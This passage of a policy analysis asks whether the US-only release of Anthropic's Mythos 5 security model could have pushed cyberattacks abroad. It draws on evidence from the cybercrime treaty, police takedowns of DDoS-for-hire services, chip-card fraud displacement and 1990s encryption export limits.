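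Their argument is convincing for Fable 5, and Anthropic's tests later supported it. It is weaker for Mythos 5. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Anthropic's tests with published Windows fixes also support this claim. Keeping Mythos from attackers did deny them some capability, but Anthropic was already doing this before the order by giving the model only to approved users.

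The order could still have reduced the risk of theft or leaks from foreign partners, though there is no public evidence on how large that risk was. It more clearly harmed those partners, who lost a tool for repairing their own systems while criminals kept the weaker tools they already had. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) made the more general point that models like Mythos can help defenders worldwide.

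### OpenAI and testing before release

OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Wingrove and Metz report. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5, the company said it would offer the model first to selected partners whom the government had approved, and release it more widely in the following weeks. No foreign organisation could join the preview without the government's consent.

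On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought Mythos through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). European defenders therefore still had a strong AI model after losing Mythos 5, but they had to rely on a different American company for it.

An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before their release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). After the June dispute, Anthropic promised officials more early access so they could test its models and their safeguards. American officials can therefore object to a model before foreign customers see it.

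Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Lutnick wrote on X that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Testing is voluntary, but developers now know that an export order may follow if they ignore an objection. Axios notes that the department also kept the power to withdraw access again. A foreign bank that builds its defences around an American model therefore has to plan for losing it at a few hours' notice.

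### When foreign organisations regained access

Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5 to American organisations but does not seem to have announced when its foreign partners would regain access. The access history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists no such date. Some foreign partners may have regained access during the summer without an announcement, since Anthropic was adding Glasswing members in collaboration with the government.

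On 21 August, foreign companies gained an indirect route to Mythos 5. From that date, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could have the model scan their code through the company's Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse. Anthropic has published no nationality condition for the service, which now runs on Mythos 5.2.

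Direct access seems to have taken longer. As of September, only US organisations could get the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal website. That page is the only source for the claim.

On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for access to the Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals a version with fewer blocks. Existing members of Project Glasswing move into the programme without applying again. The published rules contain no limit by country or nationality, which is the clearest sign that foreign organisations could again seek direct access, almost four months after the order.

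### Who outside the United States can get Mythos 5.2

A foreign organisation can apply at three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
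| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | None |

Defense Access is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital in Nairobi could apply if it has a paid plan, can prove its identity and uses basic protections such as two-factor login. A volunteer who maintains open-source software could apply as an individual.

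Higher levels of access have stricter requirements. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a year-old business registration, at least two staff with recognised certificates in offensive security and evidence of recent work for a client. It must also run background checks on its staff. Firms in countries with few certified testers will find these requirements harder to meet, whatever their nationality.

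Anthropic can still take a country into account. In October it listed reasons it might turn an organisation down, which included the local legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the model to other uses or a government compels access. The US government helps review every application for the highest level, and Anthropic says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's general terms still exclude Chinese companies.

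An organisation that does not qualify for access to Mythos can hire an approved security firm, which may apply to use the model on that organisation's systems. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the customer may see only the finished report or repair. This could suit a small water company with no programmers.

By December, most defenders outside the United States were not formally banned from access but had to apply for it. It is unclear how many foreign organisations Anthropic has approved. American public bodies were still getting special attention. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive US government work.

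### Whether the US-only release could have moved attacks

Attackers would go abroad only after American organisations became harder to break into. From 26 June, only these organisations had Mythos 5. If this period ended with the new rules of 6 October, it lasted 102 days, though it was shorter for partners who regained access earlier. No customer had the model in the two weeks before 26 June.

That is enough time to find many flaws. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, says one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The review would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

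Repairs take time, so American defences could have changed very little in the four days before the government lifted the controls. Some may well have improved before October, though. Suppose an approved software company found a flaw on 26 June and released a fix two weeks later. If its customers needed another 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, to install it everywhere, they would have finished around 22 August. A bank that repaired its own private code could have been much quicker.

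Many of these organisations had been using Mythos Preview since the spring, so Mythos 5 was also an upgrade for them. Anthropic reports that some participants in its limited programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Most of that period came before the US-only release, so the figure is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 added. Like Anthropic's earlier totals, it counts vulnerabilities rather than failed attacks.

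Newspapers around the world reported the restriction, so attackers could easily learn about it. They could assume that a foreign target, such as a German manufacturer, did not have Mythos 5. But they would not know whether an American manufacturer had it, because the government had approved only a little over 100 organisations nationwide. A gang that wanted to avoid Mythos could still find targets in the United States, where nearly every hospital, school and small business also lacked it.

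Foreign defenders had other tools, and the gap between those tools and Mythos has since changed. In Anthropic's own test of rediscovering known flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3%, slightly above Mythos 5.1 at 78.3%. Mythos 5.2 then reached 89.6%. The public version of Opus 5.5 blocks some of this work, but approved security professionals can get a version with fewer blocks. A country that waits a few months for the newest Mythos may still have a model close to the previous one in capability.

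A rough calculation gives an idea of how much crime could have moved abroad. If each of 100 approved organisations normally suffered one serious criminal break-in a year, together they would suffer about 28 in 102 days. If Mythos 5 prevented half of these, and every criminal it stopped found a victim abroad instead, other countries would have had 14 more break-ins. These assumptions are invented, and all but the first favour a high estimate. Even 140 more break-ins would be hard to spot in worldwide crime figures. The approved organisations matter more than their number suggests, because many of them make software or run services for thousands of others, but the protection they give their customers also reaches the foreign ones.

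Nobody appears to have measured attacks before and after the order, and the order's effect would be hard to isolate. Within a few weeks, Anthropic expanded Glasswing and released, withdrew and re-released Fable 5, while OpenAI's models were also reaching more users. Some Glasswing members had access to Mythos Preview throughout.

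## Denial-of-service attacks: what a treaty and police takedowns did

Researchers have measured what happened to distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks when some countries began enforcing a cybercrime treaty and others did not. In a DDoS attack, many computers, often ones the attacker has secretly taken over, overload a target with traffic so that its real users can't reach it.

Denial-of-service attackers can easily switch victims. Someone who floods online casinos with traffic to extort a ransom can switch from a British casino to a Malaysian one by entering a different internet address. If national measures displace any kind of cybercrime to other countries, they should displace denial-of-service attacks.

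### The Convention on Cybercrime

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime was the first international treaty on the subject. It aims to align national laws, improve each country's ability to investigate and increase cooperation between countries (Vatis, *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*). Countries outside Europe can also join. Rwanda became the 78th party in January 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025).

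Cooperation matters because most of the evidence is abroad. If someone uses hijacked computers in Japan to flood a French bank with traffic, the French police need connection records from Japanese internet providers, which may soon delete them. Under the convention, France can ask Japan to have the records preserved while France prepares a formal request for them, but a country outside the treaty has no duty under it to comply.

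### Comparing 106 countries

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied attacks against 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. During those years, 23 of the countries enforced the convention, starting at different times.

The attackers in this data put random false sender addresses on their traffic. A computer under attack replies to those addresses, which are scattered across the internet. Researchers can monitor a large block of unused addresses for these replies. Because nobody at those addresses sent any messages, a reply that arrives there shows that the computer sending it is under attack. The researchers can look up that computer's country, but they can't tell where the attacker is.

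Hui and colleagues measured the daily number of attacked computers in each country relative to the number it had online. They compared each country with its own earlier level and trend, and removed worldwide changes on any given day. They also adjusted for changes in income, unemployment, internet use, the quality of government and domestic cybercrime laws. Adjusting for these laws matters because 46 countries introduced them in this period without ratifying the convention.

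Displacement makes a treaty look more effective than it is, unless researchers measure the displacement separately. Suppose attacks fall from 100 to 90 in a country that starts enforcing the treaty and rise from 100 to 110 in similar countries that don't. If attacks in the first country would also have risen to 110 without the treaty, the treaty reduced them by about 18%. But if 5 of the extra attacks elsewhere had moved from the first country, attacks there would have risen only to 105 without the treaty, and the reduction was about 14%.

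### Fewer attacks inside the treaty, more outside

Enforcing the convention reduced DDoS attacks by at least 11.8%. In countries that enforced it in full, the reduction was as much as 68.7%, according to HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works. Enforcement could have spared an estimated 96 computers per country per day.

The estimated reduction grew over time, from about 19% in a country's first year of enforcement to 24% in the second, 38% in the third and 67% in the fourth, according to the paper's appendices. The later figures are based on fewer countries.

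Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, formally opting out of parts of the treaty. Attacks showed no similar reduction in countries that had opted out of international cooperation, and were even higher in those that had limited their duty to preserve data for foreign police. The risk of police in different countries working together seems to have deterred attackers, rather than treaty membership alone.

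Attacks rose in countries that did not enforce the convention. Hui and colleagues estimated the increase using the connections between each country's computer networks and those abroad. For every additional ten percentage points of a country's connections that led to enforcing countries, the number of attacked computers rose by about 2%, and a 30-point increase would mean about 7% more. Attacks fell further in enforcing countries that had many connections to one another.

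The 2% comes from one of the paper's supplementary checks and is indirect evidence, since no one observed an attacker switching from a victim in France to one elsewhere. The same check found that connections to countries with strong domestic laws were associated with slightly fewer attacks, so tougher enforcement in one country did not always push attacks into the countries linked to it. Unlike Gonzalez-Navarro's estimates for Mexican car theft, the published estimates do not show what share of the prevented attacks moved.

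### How far to trust the result

Countries chose whether to join the treaty. Those ready to enforce it may also have been hiring cybercrime police or buying better network equipment, which could have reduced attacks without any treaty. To test for this, Hui and colleagues compared only the 23 enforcing countries with one another, using their different start dates, and found that attacks fell by about 16%. The fall was about 13% among Council of Europe members alone, and about 44% when they compared countries that began enforcing in 2006 with countries that never did.

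All these estimates are in the same direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Oddly, attacks in 2004 were about 28% higher than expected in the countries that already enforced the treaty. There was no clear difference in 2005, and the reductions began only in 2006. If some countries started enforcing the treaty when attacks on them were unusually high, part of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

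The method detects only attacks that use random false addresses. If attackers switched to hijacked computers that use their own addresses, the count would fall even though the attacks continued. Such a switch could explain the result only if it was more common in attacks on enforcing countries. This is possible, because those countries may have had better filters against false addresses.

The treaty study also includes posts from a hacker forum as evidence that attackers think about the law. One user advised routing attacks through a country that does not cooperate with the victim's. But many others wrote that the police would never bother with them, and most of the worried posts were about the law where the attacker lived, while the study is about where the victims lived. Most of the posts date from 2009 to 2011, after the attacks in the data.

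A simpler theory is that attacks follow internet use. *What drives cybercrime?*, which adapts a model of international trade to DDoS attacks, predicts that countries with many internet users are the most attractive targets, and its data fit this prediction. Internet use probably explains much of why the United States suffers more attacks than Rwanda. It explains less of the change in attacks after a country began enforcing the treaty, because Hui and colleagues accounted for the number of users.

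The data are also nearly twenty years old. NETSCOUT's *2H 2025 Threat Report* (2026) counted more than 8 million DDoS attacks in 203 countries and territories in six months. The treaty now has more than three times as many parties as the study had enforcing countries, so an attacker who wants to avoid it has fewer places to go. The direction of the 2017 result is therefore more useful than its percentages.

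### When one country acts alone

*The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (Png, Wang and Wang, 2008) found only limited evidence that a country's enforcement reduced attacks originating within it. But after enforcement in the United States, attacks originating in other countries rose substantially.

The method comes from finance, where analysts predict what a share would have earned on a normal day and attribute any difference between that and its actual return after an announcement to the news. Png and Wang (2007), an earlier version of the work, predicts the number of attacks in each country on each day from its unemployment rate and the number of newly published software vulnerabilities. It then compares the prediction with the actual number of attacks after governments took action. The method works only if nothing else unusual happened on the same days.

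In *Cyber Attacks*, a later working paper on 62 countries, Wang and Kim (2009) found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16 to 25%. So a treaty that many countries enforced seems to have deterred attackers, while American enforcement alone mostly moved the origin of attacks to other countries.

These origin studies are weaker evidence about displacement from restricted AI than the study of victims. The origin of an attack is the location of the computer that sends the traffic, and the person behind it may live elsewhere. After an American crackdown, criminals might rent computers in another country and continue to attack the same American companies. The attackers' equipment would then have moved abroad without creating new victims there.

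### Attacks for hire

In the 2010s people could start buying DDoS attacks from websites known as booters or stressers. These sites charge $10 to $20 a month for attacks strong enough to disconnect a rival in an online game. Most victims are home users. The customers tend to be young and inexperienced, and few of them hide their own IP addresses, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

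*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined what police action did to this market. Its main data came from decoy servers. Many booters use reflection, in which they send a small request to a badly configured server with the victim's address as the sender, and the server sends a much larger answer to the victim. The Cambridge group ran servers that looked suitable for this and recorded whom the attackers tried to hit. It also collected the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers.

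From these records they modelled the number of attacks expected each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and school holidays. Attacks fell clearly below that level five times, each close to a known event.

| Event | Attacks worldwide | Duration | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: the site HackForums closes its market for booters | −30% | 13 weeks | France −52%, UK −48%, Poland no clear change |
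| December 2017: a court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks | No clear change in the US, Germany or Poland |
| April 2018: police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter | −21% | 3 weeks | Netherlands +146% |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai | −40% | 8 weeks | No clear change in Russia or France |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators | −32% | 10 weeks | US −49%, France no clear change |

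The researchers first found the dips and then looked for events to match them, which makes chance matches more likely. Several other arrests and sentences in those years did not coincide with a dip. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect and that the drop in October 2018 probably also had other causes. They are more confident about the broad actions of October 2016 and December 2018, which made it harder to find a working booter anywhere.

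After the FBI acted, attacks also fell in the UK, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. This is a diffusion of benefits: a booter will attack an address in any country, so closing one protects potential victims everywhere. France was an exception, possibly because French customers had booters in their own language. The paper's discussion describes Russia as unaffected too, but its estimates show a fall of about a third there. China's figures did not change in response to any of the events.

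After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. This does not fit the idea that attackers avoid countries with active police. Collier and colleagues think the attacks were reprisals.

Displacement also occurred between booters. When one closed, others carried out more attacks, though a sudden rush of customers could overwhelm a small one. The FBI's action removed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. From March 2019 the attack totals that booters published were growing again, but the decoy servers recorded little growth. The researchers believe that booters were switching from reflection to hijacked computers that send traffic directly. The decoy data alone would have made the police action look more successful than it was, and the treaty study could contain the same kind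 of error.

### Warning adverts in one country

As a cheaper measure, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018. They appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, and said that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Attacks on the UK grew throughout 2017. During the advertising campaign that growth stopped, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. The adverts seem to have kept new customers out of the market. This limited attacks on the UK because people often attack someone in their own country, such as an opponent in a game.

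The faster growth in attacks on the United States probably wasn't displacement from Britain, because the people who saw the adverts were in Britain and had no obvious reason to pick American victims instead. If some attacks did move, they would be hard to see in the American figures, because the UK received only about 16% as many attacks as the United States.

The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that police later ran similar campaigns in other European countries, with mixed short-term results.

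### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

That paper, which shares several authors with the 2019 study, studies what was then the largest action against booters. American, British and Dutch police seized booters' web domains in two waves and redirected visitors to a warning page that the researchers ran. The NCA also set up fake booters, which let customers register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

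| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for six weeks at most | No clear change |

The first wave took about half of all working booters offline. Those that came back under new addresses had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered within six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Smaller new ones replaced much of the rest. The 20 to 40% drop in attacks may be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas, so it is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the takedowns.

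Nine of the 11 booters in the second wave had already lost their domains in the first. Their operators had learned from it, and typically had a working site within about an hour of registering a new domain. Some had also moved part of their business out of American reach. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second. The second figure covers only 13 domains, but displacement theory predicts such a fall when one country's police can seize any domain registered there.

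The study reports worldwide totals, so it cannot show whether attacks moved from one country's victims to another's. A quarter of the visitors in its records went to more than one of the seized or fake booters, which suggests that many customers knew where else to go.

The market has since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, one company, Cloudflare, blocked 18.2 million attacks on its own and its customers' networks, about three times as many as a year earlier. Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (2026) found that short, medium-sized attacks of the kind booters sell became more frequent. The very largest attacks fell from 805 to 251 in a single quarter. Cloudflare links this drop to police action early in 2026 against four networks of hijacked devices, but the connection is uncertain because there were still 805 of these attacks in the quarter after the police action.

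### Punishment and failure

Treaties and arrests make an attack riskier for the attacker, while security AI makes it more likely to fail. Either can lead a criminal who is choosing between two countries to attack the one without that protection.

In the earlier example of two countries, the attacker's expected gain is at first 20 in A and 12 in B. If A's police create a 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected gain in A falls to 10, and B becomes the better choice. Security AI that cuts the success rate in A from 20% to 14% has almost the same effect.

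An attacker whom no police force can reach, such as a ransomware gang protected by its own government, faces almost no chance of punishment, so A still yields 20 after it joins the treaty. But security AI still lowers the gang's success rate, so it can displace professional criminals whom the treaty never deterred. These criminals do far more damage than teenagers who buy attacks on their opponents in a game.

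Other differences make displacement by AI less likely. A ransomware gang cannot switch countries as easily as a DDoS attacker, who can flood almost any address. Protection from AI can also reach countries that don't have the AI. A country outside the convention does not share in its neighbours' police cooperation, but a country without Mythos can install a repair that an American company made with it. Repairs to shared software therefore resemble the FBI's action of December 2018, which reduced attacks in countries that had no part in it. Private repairs are more like the treaty, because they protect only those who have them.

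DDoS attacks would probably change little. A flood of traffic works even if the victim's software has no flaws, so finding and fixing flaws does not stop it. Fixing flaws in home routers and cameras could still help victims everywhere, because those devices would be harder to hijack and attackers would have fewer machines to send traffic from.

The treaty's effect also took years to build, while American organisations had Mythos 5 to themselves for about 102 days at most. If attackers learn about better defences as slowly as they seem to have learned about the treaty, that was too short for many of them to switch to targets in other countries. They might learn faster from failed attacks than from a change in the law, because they can see at once that an attack has failed, while a higher risk of arrest takes longer to notice. Booter operators adapted within days when they lost their websites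 overnight.

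## Chip payment cards: fraud when countries adopt a defence at different times

Britain largely finished moving its payment cards from magnetic stripes to computer chips in 2006, while the United States began in earnest only in 2015. Like security AI, a chip makes attacks fail, whereas the cybercrime treaty made attacks riskier for the attacker. Banks record how much money thieves take and often where they take it, so card fraud is easier to follow across borders than most cybercrime.

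### Why thieves can copy a stripe but not a chip

A magnetic stripe stores the account number, the expiry date and a verification code that stays the same for every purchase. A thief who reads the stripe once can therefore make a card that passes the same checks. Sullivan writes in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, that the thief needs only a computer, a device that reads and writes stripes, and a card to overwrite, such as a gift card.

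A chip contains a secret key. For each purchase, it uses the key to compute a new code from the account details and a number unique to that purchase. The bank repeats the calculation and compares the results. It also refuses any code that has been used before, so a thief who records one purchase can't reuse its code.

European banks left the stripe on their new chip cards so that customers could still pay in the United States and other countries without chip readers. Thieves could therefore hide a card reader in an English petrol station, film customers typing their PINs and send the data to accomplices abroad. The accomplices wrote the data onto a blank card and used it in an American shop or cash machine, which read only the stripe. They preferred cash machines because stolen goods sell at a discount. They typically took over 80% of the money within two to three hours of starting, according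 to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*.

### British cards at home and abroad

Britain's system, called chip and PIN, spread quickly from 2004. The table shows losses from counterfeit cards. The totals come from the UK payments association, APACS, as reproduced in Electronic Payments International. The figures for losses abroad come from American Banker, and the domestic figures come from *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Missing values were calculated by subtraction.

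| Counterfeit losses on UK cards (£ million) | In the UK | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 106 | 24 | 130 |
| 2006 | 46 | 53 | 99 |
| 2007 | 31 | 113 | 144 |
| 2010 | 17 | 31 | 48 |

From 2004 to 2006, losses in the UK fell by £60 million and losses abroad rose by £29 million, so total losses fell. If the whole increase abroad was displacement, it offset about half of the UK reduction. The equivalent share in the Mexican study of car theft was a little under a fifth.

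A year later, fraud abroad had risen by more than fraud at home had fallen. Simple displacement can explain the whole increase only if domestic fraud would otherwise have kept growing. It may have done, since counterfeit losses rose by 17% in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*. Gangs were also getting better at stealing card data in bulk. In 2006 Shell stopped taking chip and PIN payments at 600 British petrol stations after thieves tampered with its terminals and took more than £1 million.

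By 2010 losses abroad on UK cards had fallen almost to their 2004 level, because more countries had adopted chips. At the end of 2007, 53% of cash machines in Italy and about 40% in Germany still could not read them. By 2010 no European country was among the five where thieves used the most stolen UK card data. As other countries adopted chips, fraud became more concentrated in the United States, the largest country that had not. It had overtaken France as the leading location in 2007, with £24.6 million, about 12% of the £207.6 million that Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* gives for all fraud abroad on UK cards. Its share reached 23% in 2010.

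British banks usually still paid for this fraud after it moved abroad, to places such as Florida.

### Where thieves used European cards

The Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) covers the euro area and several other countries, which in 2011 included Britain. That year, 78% of counterfeit fraud on SEPA cards took place outside the area, up from 61% in 2010, according to European Central Bank (ECB) figures in Finextra's *European card fraud losses fall*. For cash machines, the share rose from 67% to 95%. Thieves usually copied the cards inside SEPA and used the copies elsewhere, according to the ECB statement on EuropaWire (2013). The ECB (2013) attributed this pattern to thieves' preference for weak standards such as the magnetic stripe.

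These figures are shares, so they do not prove that fraud outside SEPA grew. If fraud outside had stayed constant while fraud inside fell by 56%, the outside share would still have risen from 61% to 78%. The British figures are better evidence of displacement because they are amounts.

Fraud on French cards depended heavily on where they were used. According to King, thieves in 2009 took 41 cents of every €100 spent in person with French cards abroad, but only 1 cent of every €100 in France.

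The Netherlands is a closer parallel to a country that lacks security AI, because the fraud there hit its own cards. Dutch banks required a PIN and checked every debit payment immediately, so they had little fraud and saw no urgent need to adopt chips. Sullivan records that Dutch losses from copied cards rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to over €35 million in 2009, while neighbouring countries were switching to chips. Some of this rise may reflect a general growth in card copying, but the losses led Dutch banks to speed up their own switch.

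### The United States before and after October 2015

In 2004 thieves took about 5 cents of every $100 spent on American bank cards, compared with 14 pence of every £100 on British cards. American shops checked nearly every payment with the bank at once, while British shops often did not. By 2010 the American rate had risen to 9 cents, passing the British rate for the first time. King considers the magnetic stripe one cause among several. The American data from those years are patchy.

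By 2014, counterfeit fraud on American cards made up 24% of card fraud losses worldwide, according to Martin Warwick of the analytics company FICO, who cites the Nilson Report, an industry newsletter. A weaker source, Shopify's leaflet for shopkeepers *Merchant Store Owner Fraud Liability Shift Overview*, puts the American share of all credit card fraud at nearly half. Part of any such share is due to Americans' heavy use of cards, so it is more useful to compare fraud relative to spending. By that measure, in-person fraud was more than three times as common in the United States as in Australia, France or Britain in 2012, 2015 and 2016, according to the Atlanta Fed's *We're Number 1, but Why* (2020).

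American card networks sped up the switch to chip cards by changing who paid for fraud. Until 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually covered counterfeit purchases in shops. From that date, a shop had to pay if the customer's card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

Counterfeit fraud then fell by 14%, from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve report *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). The share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3% to 26%. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

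The improvement did not last for all cards. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) covers debit cards up to 2021. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On smaller networks, which traditionally require a PIN, it fell from 3.2 to 1.7 cents from 2015 to 2021. Counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per €100 in France and per A$100 in Australia.

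One likely reason is that American cards and terminals still support the magnetic stripe. A thief can put a damaged chip on a counterfeit card, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead.

The American switch seems to have helped British banks. Counterfeit losses on UK cards changed little for several years after 2010, then fell sharply in 2016 and 2017, to £24.2 million. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (EMV is the international standard for chip cards), suggests that the spread of chip readers, particularly in the United States, had left fewer places to use a copied British card. The ECB gives the same explanation for a drop in counterfeit fraud at cash machines outside SEPA in 2019.

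### From shops to online purchases

A thief can also stay in the same country and buy things online, where the shop receives only the card's details and cannot check the chip. Fraud losses from remote purchases (online, by phone or by post) on UK cards more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, from £151 million to £328 million. In 2005 APACS said that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*. APACS later stressed that online shopping was also growing quickly.

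The two explanations can be compared by dividing remote fraud by the value of online shopping.

| Year | Remote fraud on UK cards | Online shopping | Fraud per £100 of online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | £96 million | £6.6 billion | £1.45 |
| 2006 | £213 million | £30.2 billion | £0.70 |
| 2007 | £291 million | £34 billion | £0.85 |
| 2008 | £328 million | £41.2 billion | £0.80 |

The last column is only a rough indicator, because the fraud figures include phone and postal orders while the shopping figures do not. From 2001 to 2006, remote fraud grew much more slowly than online shopping, so the growth of shopping could explain the whole increase. After 2006, fraud grew faster than shopping. If it had only kept pace, it would have reached about £290 million in 2008, £38 million less than the actual figure. That difference is modest compared with the £147 million fall in losses at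 British shops between 2004 and 2006. But if remote fraud would otherwise have continued to fall relative to shopping, displacement was larger than £38 million.

In the United States, remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion between 2015 and 2016, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The reported fraud rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would account for roughly $0.4 billion of the increase. In-person fraud fell by about as much as the remaining $0.8 billion.

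Remote fraud was already becoming more common before the switch, so this match is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the remote fraud rate on the largest debit networks rose more in the two years before the switch than in the two years after. In many other countries, according to the paper, the rate jumped soon after chips arrived. American thieves may have had less reason to go online because they could still copy magnetic stripes, and American shops already had better tools for spotting online fraud.

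Better online checks later also reduced remote fraud. In Britain, the share of surveyed online shops that accepted 3-D Secure, which asks the buyer for a password, rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011. Over roughly the same period, total losses on UK cards fell from their 2008 peak of £610 million to £341 million.

### The five tests

Chip cards clearly meet the first four tests for displacement between countries. Copied cards became much harder to use in Britain, as the fall in domestic losses shows. Thieves could see the chip on the front of a card, and banks and newspapers announced which countries were switching. A gang with accomplices abroad could move easily, since it only had to send them the data. Many foreign cash machines and almost all American shops still relied on the magnetic stripe for years.

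The fifth test, whether fraud abroad rose more than it otherwise would have, is harder to judge because none of these figures come from a comparison as careful as the Mexican car study or the study of the cybercrime treaty. But the timing is consistent with displacement. Fraud abroad on UK cards was falling in 2003, according to Pinsent Masons, before most people had a chip card. It rose as Britain switched to chip cards and fell as other countries did. General growth in card crime would explain the rise but not the later fall.

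There is weaker evidence that the European switch increased fraud on American cards. Fraud on those cards did rise, but large thefts of card data within the United States could have caused much of the increase.

### How security AI differs

Card thieves could take money in another country without changing victims, because a copied British card gave access to the same bank account in Miami as in London. In the earlier two-country example, this would make a target worth as much in B as in A. By contrast, a ransomware gang that leaves American hospitals for Kenyan ones has to find new victims, who may be able to pay much less.

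British banks paid for fraud in America, so they had a reason to press American banks to adopt chips, and APACS said in 2009 that the industry was doing so. An American hospital with better software has no similar reason to help hospitals abroad, because it pays nothing when a gang attacks one of them instead.

A chip protects only the card it is in, so the more than 100 million chip cards in Britain did not protect a card from an Ohio bank. In contrast, a single fix to shared software can protect users in every country.

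Even when countries share software repairs, an old weakness can remain in use, as the magnetic stripe did on chip cards. American debit cards had chips in 2021, yet counterfeit fraud on the largest networks was as common as in 2015. Similarly, organisations often keep old software running because other equipment depends on it, and attackers can keep exploiting its flaws after a safer version is available.

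American banks could have adopted chips years earlier but judged the cost too high. A foreign bank may be willing to pay for Mythos but unable to get it, and a rule like the 2015 liability change could not give it access. Such a rule could still encourage organisations to install software fixes that are already available.

The gap between British and US adoption also lasted about nine years, far longer than the US-only release of Mythos 5. Even though the defence was visible and easy to get around, counterfeit losses abroad on British cards took about two years to double.

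## US limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States let its residents use encryption of any strength but restricted what its companies could sell abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and web browsers use it to protect passwords and card numbers sent to websites. Among the older cases, these export limits come closest to a government keeping a strong defence largely at home.

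### Encryption as a munition

American law put encryption on the same export list as weapons. A company needed the State Department's permission to sell a listed product abroad, which could take a long time to get, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). From 1992 the government made an exception for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit "export" version elsewhere.

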